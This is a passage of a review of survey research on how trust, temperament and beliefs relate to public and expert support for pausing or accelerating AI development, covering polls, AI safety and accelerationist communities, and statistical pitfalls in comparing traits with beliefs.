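*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by Justin Bullock and colleagues, is one of the few studies to compare trust with something close to a strategy preference. It uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The respondents came from online panels and matched the census on age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and region.

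Bullock and colleagues drew on earlier research on energy and the environment to form their expectations. People who trust their government more tend to accept environmental policies even when these raise taxes, while people who trust the fuel industry are less supportive of regulating it. The table shows how they measured each kind of trust for AI and which two policies they asked about.

| Measure | What the questions covered |
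|---|---|
| Trust in government | Trust in governments as a part of AI systems; whether governments have the power to regulate AI development; whether they have the power to enforce the rules effectively |
| Trust in companies | Trust in companies as a part of AI systems; whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits; whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions |
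| Trust in AI | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI |
| Support for slowing AI | Public campaigns to slow development; government regulation that slows it, with one statement in favour and one against |
| Support for bans | Bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI |

All the scales run from 1 to 7. Average support was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans, a little above the midpoint of 4. Respondents had little trust in governments (3.09) and only slightly more in companies (3.42). Answers to the two questions about governments' power averaged 4.79 and 4.84, so Americans seem to have thought that governments could regulate AI, even though they had little trust in them.

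The researchers then predicted support for each policy from the three kinds of trust, controlling for age, gender, ethnicity, income, education, political orientation and exposure to AI. The standardised coefficients follow.

| | Slowing AI | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 |

A person one standard deviation more trusting of government than an otherwise similar person was about a third of a point more supportive of slowing AI. Background characteristics alone explained 8 per cent of the variance in support for slowing AI and 6 per cent of the variance in support for bans. Adding trust raised these figures to 28 and 20 per cent. Much of this increase probably comes from trust in AI, which is less informative than it looks because trusting a technology and not wanting to restrict it are similar attitudes.

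Politics made little difference. Conservatives were no more or less supportive of slowing AI than liberals, and slightly more supportive of bans (0.10). If people opposed restrictions mainly because they were suspicious of government, conservatives would probably have been less supportive of both.

When the researchers added perceived risk, that variable alone improved their predictions a good deal, and all the trust coefficients shrank. The coefficient linking trust in companies to support for slowing AI fell by about half, to −0.14, and the link between trust in companies and support for bans disappeared. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies matters mainly because it affects how much danger people see. Someone who believes that OpenAI has its models under control, for example, has less reason to want a ban. But fear of AI could equally make people lose trust in the companies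 that build it.

### Why trust in government changes sign

The positive coefficient for trust in government is odd, because people who trust governments more are on average less supportive of slowing AI. The table shows figures for the single question about trust in governments and for the full measure, which adds two questions about power.

| | Single question | All three questions |
|---|---|---|
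| Correlation with trust in companies | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with trust in AI | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Correlation with support for slowing AI | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for slowing AI, with other trust held fixed | 0.09 | 0.23 |

People who trust governments mostly trust companies and AI as well, and those two kinds of trust go with opposition to slowing AI down. A simple correlation mixes all of this together. It is roughly the coefficient for trust in governments, plus the coefficient for each other kind of trust multiplied by that kind's correlation with trust in governments. When the researchers used the single question, the coefficients for trust in companies and in AI were −0.21 and −0.38, which gives

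0.09 + 0.68 × (−0.21) + 0.62 × (−0.38) = −0.29.

This is almost exactly the correlation of −0.28 in the table, even though the sum leaves out age and the other background characteristics. Trust in governments contributes a small positive amount, but the other terms in the sum outweigh it.

Holding the other kinds of trust fixed means comparing people who have the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI. If two people both think the AI companies are reckless, but one trusts governments and the other trusts nobody, the one who trusts governments is a little more likely to want AI slowed, presumably because she thinks governments could slow it.

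The strength of this association depends heavily on the measure of trust. With the single question, one standard deviation more trust in governments goes with only about 0.14 points more support on the seven-point scale, and the statistical evidence is modest (p ≈ 0.02). The larger coefficient of 0.23 depends on the two questions about power, which don't really measure trust. A libertarian who believes that governments have the power to regulate AI, but wishes they didn't, would score high on both.

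Bullock and colleagues defend the full measure because they see competence as part of trust, but they warn against applying their results to trust in government more broadly. They show most clearly that people who think governments are able to regulate AI are keener for them to do it. The belief that governments are able to regulate AI is mostly empirical, and a person could change it after reading about how inspectors would count AI chips.

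### What general trust would do

A generally trusting person would have more faith in governments, companies and machines. Based on the coefficients for the single question, someone whose trust in all three was one standard deviation above average would be 0.50 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI, or about 0.8 of a point. A trusting temperament would then make people less likely to support a pause, even though a pause needs trustworthy governments.

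Distrust also gives people reasons both for and against stopping the companies. A cynic doubts the companies but also doubts the governments that would have to stop them. In these data, doubts about companies and AI outweigh doubts about governments.

A person one standard deviation above average in trust in governments, one below average in trust in companies and average in trust in AI would be 0.30 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI than average. But such people are rare. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.68 between the two kinds of trust means that fewer than 1 person in 100 is at least that far above average in trust in governments and that far below in trust in companies. Most of the differences in trust are between people who trust both and people who trust neither, so a poll that covered only trust in government would mainly measure those differences.

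This is an inference, because the analysis didn't include a question about trusting other people in general. Part of the 0.68 may also come from the survey's format. Respondents rated governments and companies on the same sliding scale, as two "parts" of AI systems, and someone who dislikes AI might mark down every part. Asking about trust in governments and companies before mentioning AI would better show how general the trait is.

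### Uncertainty and self-regulation in Europe

A person who dislikes uncertainty might want the state to take charge of AI, or might be content as long as somebody does. In *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024) looked for this difference between countries, using answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries to a November 2019 Eurobarometer survey. The survey asked people which of several statements about making sure AI is ethical they agreed with most. About 58 per cent chose the statement that public policy intervention was needed, and 18 per cent the statement that the industry could deal with the issues itself.

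The researchers compared these answers with each country's uncertainty avoidance, which is how threatened people in a culture feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Geert Hofstede, who developed the measure, scored countries from 0 to 100. Of the ten countries, Denmark scores lowest at 23 and Poland highest at 93. Each score describes a whole country, unlike the ambiguity aversion that economists measure in individuals with urn experiments, so it can't show that a person who hates uncertainty wants any particular kind of regulation.

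After controlling for people's age, politics and other characteristics, Wilczek and colleagues found no overall link between uncertainty avoidance and wanting public intervention, but they did find a link with preferring industry self-regulation. Each extra point of uncertainty avoidance was associated with about 1.6 per cent higher odds of that preference. If that held across the whole range, the odds would be about three times as high in Poland as in an otherwise similar Denmark.

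Specific worries may explain part of this. In countries with more uncertainty avoidance, people were more likely to worry that they would have nobody to complain to when AI caused problems, and that it would be unclear who was responsible, for instance after a self-driving car crashed. Those who worried about having nobody to complain to had 38 per cent higher odds of wanting public intervention and 23 per cent lower odds of choosing self-regulation. Worry about unclear responsibility went with 39 per cent higher odds of wanting public intervention, but also 43 per cent higher odds of choosing self-regulation. So a company that accepts responsibility may satisfy some worried people, while those who want somewhere to complain look to the state.

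However, the statistical evidence for the uncertainty avoidance result is fragile. The researchers also controlled for each country's type of media system, which divides the ten countries into five pairs. The estimated effect of uncertainty avoidance therefore depends only on differences within each pair. Britain and Ireland both score 35, so they contribute nothing, and Austria and Germany are only 5 points apart. Roughly two-thirds of the information comes from comparing Poland with the Czech Republic. Any other difference between Poles and Czechs could produce the same result, and the large number of respondents doesn't rule this out.

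Trust may be the missing factor. Without controls, people in countries with more uncertainty avoidance were somewhat less likely to want public intervention (a correlation of −0.14). Denmark and Sweden, which have the lowest uncertainty avoidance scores, are well known for high trust in government. Danes may be no more comfortable with the unknown than anyone else, but want the state to regulate AI because they think it will do the job well. Wilczek and colleagues had no measure of trust, so they could not test this explanation.

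### Who Americans want in charge

In a September 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll, Americans most often said that companies and the government should manage AI together. Respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage it responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. These answers fall short of support for a lab-led plan, though favoring shared management doesn't amount to asking for a halt.

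Other polls seem to contradict these findings, largely because of the options they offer. In December 2025, a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* had 1,001 registered voters choose a single overseer for AI. The tech industry came first with 28 per cent, followed by state governments with 26, Congress with 24 and the president with 11. Fox News accurately called the voters divided, but the three government options together received 61 per cent, more than twice the industry's share.

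In another Fox News poll, voters could assign a great deal of responsibility to more than one group. Fifty-four per cent assigned it to the tech industry, 51 per cent to the federal government and 39 per cent to the states. That fits the CBS News result better, but people can say that a company has a responsibility without trusting the company to meet it.

Companies fare much worse when questions mention trust directly. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 82 per cent of American voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI. It also reported that 56 per cent supported having a federal agency do it, while 14 per cent were opposed. The think tank behind the poll favours caution about AI, so its choice of questions may have contributed to these results. But the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times also found little confidence in companies'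 ability to regulate themselves, and most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

People who want caution don't always want the government in charge. In the December 2025 poll, women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and voters over 65 to support a slower pace. Yet women and younger voters preferred to have the tech industry monitor its own creations, while men and older voters preferred Congress. The views of women and younger voters would be hard to place on a line from a pause to a lab-led plan. They may think that whoever built a system understands it best.

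People can want AI to be regulated even if they doubt their government can do it well. A KPMG study of 17 countries found that 71 per cent of people thought AI regulation was necessary. But only 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in Britain had confidence in their government's ability to regulate it, compared with 70 per cent in India and 86 per cent in China, though some people in China may have been reluctant to criticise the government to a pollster.

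A worldwide pause also requires people to trust foreign governments. In the Pew Research Center report *How People Around the World View AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. This is a problem for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because the United States and China would lead it. A German who wants AI stopped might well object to a treaty led by those two countries.

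Some people seem to trust the technology more than any of these institutions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* covers about 4,000 participants around the world. In survey rounds between March and August 2025, they consistently said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. They might still support a pause, since they were probably thinking of the chatbots they use, which have given most of them little trouble, and a person can like today's chatbot without wanting a more powerful successor. Still, trust in AI had the largest coefficient in Bullock's trust model, so polls on strategy would benefit from asking about it.

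### Trait, record or party

Trust in an institution depends partly on a person's disposition and partly on how they judge the institution's record. Only that judgement should change quickly in response to events. Party loyalty makes the two harder to tell apart, because it can change how people judge the same events.

UMass Amherst's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 people in August 2026. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on what counts as corruption, but their loyalties affected how they judged identical behaviour by a president. Some Americans' trust in the government would therefore presumably change the day a new president took office, before he had done anything and without any change in their temperament. A decades-long pause would span many presidencies, so a voter who trusts one administration to enforce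 it would also have to consider the next one.

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that Americans' trust in information from the federal government declined on a range of major issues between 2024 and 2026, and that fewer than half of adults now trust information from government agencies. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the two surveys, so the decline could reflect what the new government did, who ran it, or both. The average may also hide larger changes within each party if Democrats lost trust while Republicans gained it.

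Bullock's survey took place in 2023, when Biden was president. The respondents who trusted the government then may not be the ones who trust it now, so the coefficients could be different today even if nobody's character has changed.

Disapproval of a president is also easily mistaken for distrust of government. In the AP-NORC poll before the 2026 midterms, 67 per cent of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. One of those interviewed, a science teacher in Utah, disapproved because she wanted more government, complaining that it was letting the companies do whatever they wanted. She seems unlikely to oppose a pause, but a pollster who counted her as distrustful might predict that she would.

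The events of summer 2026 gave people good reason to trust AI companies less. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 73 per cent of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The hacking incident may not explain this worry, because 82 per cent of voters already distrusted tech executives on regulation in 2023. The two polls asked different questions, so we can't tell from them whether trust fell.

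Surveys that repeat the same question are more useful, and the changes they show are mostly small. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers every business that uses AI, including supermarkets with chatbots as well as frontier labs. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent between August and September, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size in these polls.

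Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. But a person who is angry about losing a job to AI may have no opinion on whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

There is little sign yet that the incidents changed how much the public trusts AI companies, perhaps because so few people trusted them to begin with. This doesn't necessarily mean that distrust is a trait, since people may have formed a low opinion of technology companies years earlier, from the record of social media, and seen no reason to revise it.

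Traits could also affect how people interpret a company's record. A trusting person might see OpenAI's disclosure of the hack as a sign that the company admits its mistakes, while a suspicious one might conclude that it can't control its own systems and wonder what else has happened. To separate the effect of temperament from that of the record, researchers would need to have measured the same people's general trust in institutions before the summer, and their trust in AI companies both before and after it. If trust in AI companies fell by a similar amount among trusting and suspicious people, they were probably judging the record. If it fell only among the suspicious, temperament would have affected how they interpreted the news.

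## Who joins AI safety and accelerationist communities

Most of the surveys so far cover the general public, but many of the people who write proposals for a pause, or argue against one, belong to small communities. The AI safety community works on preventing disasters from advanced AI. It includes alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably pursue human goals. It also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Accelerationists are on the other side, and some of them use the label "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism.

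The members of a community can come to share a temperament and an opinion in several ways, and the temperament leads to the opinion in only some of them.

### How groups grow alike

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations acquire a typical personality through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, the organisation admits those who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave, all without anyone's character changing. In 1998 Schneider and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers in 142 organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities.

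All three steps probably operate in AI safety. The student imagined earlier, who joined a forum because she enjoyed long abstract arguments, is an example of attraction. If she applies to MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, she will face plenty of competition, as at least 719 people applied to two of its rounds in 2024 and 2025. She may later leave if she dislikes the people. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), interviewees commonly complained that the movement was too insular and put people off by pushing weird or extreme views. A survey of members will miss those who were put off.

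Socialisation is different because the group changes its members. The classic example is Theodore Newcomb's study of Bennington College in the 1930s, where students from mostly conservative families became more liberal the longer they stayed.

Researchers can separate attraction from socialisation if they measure people before they join. In 2012 Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported that young German men who chose military service were already less agreeable, less neurotic and less open to experience than those who chose civilian service. Training then seemed to make them even less agreeable, and the difference was still there five years later. Both processes were at work, and a survey of soldiers alone could not have separated them.

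A similar study of AI safety could give every MATS applicant a questionnaire on temperament and AI strategy, then repeat it two years later.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Applicants and other machine learning students, before admission | Attraction |
| Admitted and rejected applicants, before admission | Selection |
| People who later leave the field and people who stay, before admission | Attrition |
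| Two years of change in people who were just admitted and just rejected | Socialisation |

The last comparison works best for people close to the cut-off, since they should be similar apart from the decision. Comparing newcomers with veterans is easier but can't replace it, because veterans are the people who stayed, and they joined when the community was smaller and perhaps attracted a different sort of person.

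### A correlation found only among members

Surveying only the members of an AI safety group can produce a false correlation between a trait and a belief, as in the earlier example of anxiety and risk estimates. The size and even the direction of that correlation depend on who joins. In a hypothetical population of 100 people, half are cautious by temperament. Half of the cautious people and half of the others give a high estimate of the risk from AI, so caution and risk estimates are unrelated. Caution and a high risk estimate each make people more likely to join an AI safety group.

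| | People | Share who join | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, high estimate | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| Cautious, low estimate | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Not cautious, high estimate | 25 | 20% | 5 |
| Not cautious, low estimate | 25 | 0% | 0 |

In the group, 10 of the 15 cautious members and all 5 of the others hold high estimates. A researcher who surveyed only members would find a correlation of −0.33 and might wrongly conclude that caution makes people see less danger.

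In this example, comparing the group with the public leads to the opposite mistake, which is to infer that cautious people see more danger. Three-quarters of members are cautious and three-quarters hold high estimates of the danger, compared with half of the whole population in each case.

The distortion depends on how the two reasons for joining combine. Suppose people with neither characteristic joined at 10 per cent instead of 0. Each characteristic would then double the chance of joining, and two-thirds of members would hold high estimates whether or not they were cautious, so the false link would disappear. If instead 40 per cent of people with both characteristics joined and only 4 per cent of everyone else, 10 of 11 cautious members would hold high estimates, compared with half of the other members, and the false link would be positive. Members' answers alone are not enough to correct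 the distortion, because the correction also depends on people who did not join.

### Alignment researchers

The most detailed psychological data on the AI safety community come from AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report on a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. They recruited nearly all respondents with a post on LessWrong, a forum popular in the community, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one, most respondents were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative.

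More than 60 per cent agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". This statement is much closer to a strategy preference than most survey questions are, though it doesn't specify who would enforce the pause. When a forum user objected that the statement combines two policies, Berg replied that the aim was to learn whether researchers found the current pace acceptable.

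On the Big Five, the alignment researchers scored higher than a general sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap on neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. However, the comparison is weak because they took the general sample from the questionnaire's validation paper, whose participants were apparently all Brazilian. Differences between young alignment researchers in other countries and Brazilians could come from age, nationality or translation as easily as from anything to do with AI.

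The evidence on caution has a similar gap. Fewer than 15 per cent of the researchers had a strong taste for risk, which the team defined as a score of at least 4 out of 5 on a standard questionnaire. But the team had no figure for the public, and most people may also score below 4.

The 18 per cent of survey respondents who helped lead an alignment organisation, roughly 22 people, were very optimistic by temperament, judging by their responses to statements about seeing the glass as half full. This doesn't fit the picture of an anxious community. Optimism evidently doesn't stop people from devoting their careers to preventing a catastrophe, and it may even help, since a pessimist might never start an organisation or might give up on it sooner. The survey also asked the same people about a pause, and AE Studio published the anonymised data, so anyone could check whether the optimists were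 less keen on one.

Some forum users suspected that the sample was mostly junior people with time to spare. Berg answered that about 80 per cent of participants had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. Senior researchers do seem less likely to support a pause, though. One user calculated from the public data that about 55 per cent of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75 per cent of those who hadn't.

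Any of the processes above could explain this gap. Through publishing, researchers meet colleagues who want AI to advance, and they may come to share that view. Supporters of a pause may give up research to campaign for one. The newest recruits, who have had little time to publish, may have joined because ChatGPT alarmed them.

### The liberty score

AE Studio also measured three moral values. Traditionalism covers respect for authority and custom, compassion covers care and fairness, and liberty covers personal freedom, private wealth and resistance to excessive government control. The researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, while their liberty scores were spread around the middle.

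Berg and colleagues then tried to predict each researcher's opinions from personality and values using a random forest. This method builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their liberty score is above 3.5, and combines their results into one prediction. The predictions were better than chance. They report that liberty was the most important feature for predicting support for a pause.

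Neither statement gives the direction of the association. A feature's importance in a random forest measures how much the predictions depend on it, but unlike a coefficient, it has no plus or minus sign. The obvious guess is that researchers who valued liberty more were less likely to support a pause, since a pause would probably require government control. The reverse is possible, because they might fear a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. A feature can also be important if people with middling scores differ from those at both extremes. A simple correlation in the public data would largely settle the question.

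Berg adds that liberty "generally mediates" researchers' willingness to support a pause. That goes beyond the evidence, because a ranking of predictors doesn't test for mediation. With about 125 people and more than a dozen overlapping scores, the ranking might also change in a new sample. Even if it held up, the finding would resemble the one about Kahan's scales, where people's attitudes to government predict their attitudes to something governments would do.

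### Effective altruists in 2018 and 2024

AE Studio gave most of the same questions to about 250 effective altruists who weren't doing technical alignment work. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the team sought people who spent more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. About 80 per cent were politically progressive, compared with 55 per cent of the alignment researchers. The effective altruists were also more agreeable and more conscientious, each by roughly a third of a standard deviation, and scored higher on compassion and lower on liberty.

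Like the alignment researchers, these effective altruists appeared more neurotic than the general population. The movement's own 2018 survey, which was earlier and larger, had found nearly the reverse. About 1,500 people completed its short Big Five questionnaire, and the analysts compared them with other people of the same age and sex. Male effective altruists were less neurotic than other men, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations among those in their twenties. The 2018 respondents were also less extraverted and less agreeable than AE Studio's respondents.

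The 2018 figures are more convincing on neuroticism because the sample was larger and the comparison accounted for age and sex. Women and younger people tend to score higher on this trait, so a demographic difference can easily look like a psychological one without that adjustment. But the 2018 questionnaire had only two items per trait, and its norms came from an online study of musical taste, whose participants may not have been typical either.

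Both surveys could also be right. AE Studio sampled only active members, six years later, and the work may make people anxious. A forum user discussing the 2018 results compared effective altruism to air traffic control, which is stressful to do but probably puts off people who are already anxious. If so, attraction would lower the group's neuroticism while socialisation raised it, and a single survey would show only the net effect.

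Personality explained little about which causes the 2018 respondents favoured. Those who were better at imagining other people's points of view were slightly less inclined to put long-term dangers such as AI ahead of poverty and mental health. A student who reanalysed the data expected the most open respondents to put AI safety first, but found no evidence that they did. Effective altruists may be too alike for such links to show up, since openness can't explain much of the disagreement within a group if nearly everyone in it is open. The survey also asked which problems deserve resources, and someone can think AI safety deserves more money without wanting a pause in AI development.

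The 2024 data provide some indirect evidence on socialisation. Effective altruists predicted that others in the movement would rate AI risk as a very promising cause, at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but the actual average was 3.84. A newcomer who adopted the perceived consensus would therefore end up more focused on AI than members actually are. Yet AE Studio found no significant difference in views of AI risk between newer and longer-standing members. Either the community doesn't change people's minds much on this subject, or it changes some members' minds while others leave.

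Alignment researchers also misjudged one another's views. Most didn't expect AI to match human abilities within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. In their written comments, some complained that the field is small and insular and that a few thought leaders have too much influence.

### Accelerationists

The best-known accelerationist text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He argues that slowing AI will cost lives that AI would have saved, and he lists the precautionary principle and existential risk among the ideas he considers enemies. His position is close to More's proactionary principle, but he pays less attention to exceptions. Andreessen also praises ambition, adventure and strength.

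The e/acc movement is slightly older. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, first wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He and his co-founders drew on thermodynamics to argue that the universe favours the growth of intelligence and energy use. In their founding notes, they disclaim any particular loyalty to biological life. Someone who shares that view might fear a future run by machines less than a safety researcher does, even if both thought it equally likely. A questionnaire on caution or optimism would probably not detect this difference in moral values.

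These texts show what kind of person their writers admire and may attract readers who see themselves that way, but they are poor evidence of what those readers are like. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies, so he would have a financial reason to oppose restrictions whatever his temperament, as would many of the founders and engineers who share his posts.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that American voters agreed less with a statement by Andreessen than with statements by Sam Altman, the investor David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley or Pope Leo XIV. Andreessen's admirers therefore hold unusual opinions, but the polling is little help in judging their personalities, which may be ordinary.

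Accelerationists and alignment researchers might be similar in temperament. Both communities appeal to people who enjoy speculating about technology and already believe that AI will be enormously powerful. If so, temperament would help explain why someone cares about AI strategy, but it would explain much less about which side they take. Researchers could test this by giving accelerationists the questionnaires that AE Studio used and comparing people of the same age, sex and occupation across the two groups.

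### Tools and agents

Outside these communities, some surveys of AI researchers have asked how fast AI should advance. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Respondents chose between never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), building it eventually but not soon, building it soon but not as fast as possible, and building more powerful systems as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

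Respondents' views on when AGI should be developed correlated with two sets of beliefs. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought that future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that humans could always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. On a five-point scale of agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

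Field calls these two distinct worldviews, but they aren't worldviews in Kahan's sense, since every statement is about AI. The evidence for them is correlations between beliefs, which don't show that people fall into two camps. Many respondents may hold some beliefs from each.

Field also tested how well people knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21 per cent knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But that correlation explains only about 5 per cent of the variance, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

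Recruitment may also explain part of the link. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and they were worried and well read in the subject. Judging by the published percentages, only about 8 respondents worked in AI safety and 14 in industry, so the 36 per cent of industry respondents who preferred rapid development would be five people.

Each respondent also read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Their opinions hardly moved. Field takes this as a sign of firmly held worldviews, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest change. Reading one passage is also very different from spending two years among people who all accept its argument.

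### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which gives a different impression of the field. The team, based at University College London, emailed nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers, and 4,260 responded in the summer of 2024. Of these, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

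When a survey team asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3 per cent mentioned existential risk, while 11 per cent mentioned malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, sees this as a corrective to media coverage of extinction in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

The 3 per cent figure for existential risk counts against the idea that most AI researchers are very worried about extinction, but it is easy to misread. A person who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could still name misinformation, because it is already happening. The figure also depends on how the team grouped the answers, since alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment were separate categories. Together with existential risk, they come to as much as 12 per cent,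 more than any single category in the list.

About half the researchers (51 per cent) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and they were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to think the benefits outweigh the risks (Tech Brew, 2025). Yet 5 per cent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. This belief seems to make some researchers want to hurry and a few others afraid.

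That combination is hard to explain by temperament alone. A researcher who thinks nobody can prevent AGI will see little use in a pause, whether she is anxious or calm. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who wants to build AGI has a motive to believe it is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues report no personality measure that might help separate these explanations.

They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from about 4 per cent of the people they emailed. The 2023 survey that Katja Grace ran with Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics the team could look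 up for non-respondents, but these seldom include opinions about AI. If a fifth of all researchers were very worried about AI, and worried people were twice as likely to answer, a third of the respondents would be very worried, even if their ages, countries and publication records matched those of the field.

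## Whether traits predict AI strategy preferences better than beliefs do

Alignment researchers and accelerationists seldom mention temperament when they defend a strategy. They talk about how AI will behave, what would be lost by delaying, and whether governments could enforce a halt. If those beliefs explain the disagreement, knowing a person's beliefs should be enough to predict which strategy she favours, and learning that she is also anxious should add little. A survey could test this, but whether temperament looks fairly important or almost irrelevant can depend on how the analyst handles the same answers.

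### One survey, two answers

Suppose a survey measures a trait such as caution, a belief such as the probability of an AI catastrophe, and support for a pause. The trait has a correlation of 0.4 with support and the belief has one of 0.6. The trait and the belief also have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. (These numbers are invented, and they are generous to the trait. No Big Five trait had a correlation above 0.22 with attitudes to AI in the American and Polish surveys.)

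A single predictor explains the square of its correlation, so the trait alone explains 16 per cent of the variance in support and the belief alone explains 36 per cent. Together they explain less than the sum of the two, because they overlap:

(0.4² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.39

| | Variance explained if entered first | Variance added if entered second |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 16% | 3% |
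| Belief | 36% | 23% |

Temperament explains 16 per cent of the variation in support by itself, but adds only 3 percentage points to a prediction that already uses the belief. The other 13 points could be credited to either predictor, and they go to whichever the analyst enters first. An analyst who enters temperament first will report a respectable effect, while one who enters it second will probably report that temperament hardly matters, though both have calculated correctly.

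Suppose that caution raises people's estimates of the danger, and that higher estimates make them favour a pause. Among equally cautious people, an estimate one standard deviation higher goes with 0.52 standard deviations more support. Caution's effect through this belief is then 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.21, or about half of its total effect of 0.40. The 3 per cent would then badly understate caution's influence, because it leaves out the effect that runs through beliefs.

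Some analysts average the two orders, which gives 9.5 points to the trait and 29.5 to the belief. Averaging is a reasonable compromise if nobody knows what causes what, but it doesn't match any particular account of the causes.

Beliefs about AI also have a built-in advantage as predictors because they concern the same subject as the preference. Whether someone expects rain today predicts whether she will take an umbrella today better than her general prudence does, though her prudence might better predict how often she carries one over a year. Likewise, a trait that adds little to a prediction of someone's view on pausing AI could still predict a good deal about her views on AI, reactors and new medicines taken together.

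### Noise and direction

People find it hard to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, and many would give a different number next week. Suppose half the variance in their answers is this kind of noise. The belief's correlation with support then falls from 0.6 to 0.42, and its correlation with the trait falls from 0.4 to 0.28. With the same respondents, the trait now adds 8.5 percentage points of explained variance instead of 3 when it is entered after the belief. Only about a quarter of the trait's effect now seems to run through the belief.

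If the noise is in the trait scores instead, the trait adds only 1.4 points. A comparison of traits and beliefs therefore favours whichever the survey measures better. This is a problem with short questionnaires, such as the Polish one with two questions per personality trait.

People's preferences could also shape their beliefs. In the example, the trait correlates equally with the belief and the preference, so swapping the two in the analysis gives identical coefficients. If the preference caused the belief and not the reverse, the belief would have no effect on anyone's preference but would still predict 36 per cent of the variance in it.

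O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their survey of Americans. They note that models with different causal arrows can fit the same data equally well, and that their main evidence for the directions they chose is theoretical argument. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence for any one model.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Two of the American surveys allow a rough comparison. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, the survey on trust and slowing AI, Justin Bullock and colleagues added their predictors in three steps.

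| Predictors in the model | Variance explained: slowing AI | Variance explained: bans |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, politics and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
| The same, plus trust | 28% | 20% |
| The same, plus perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

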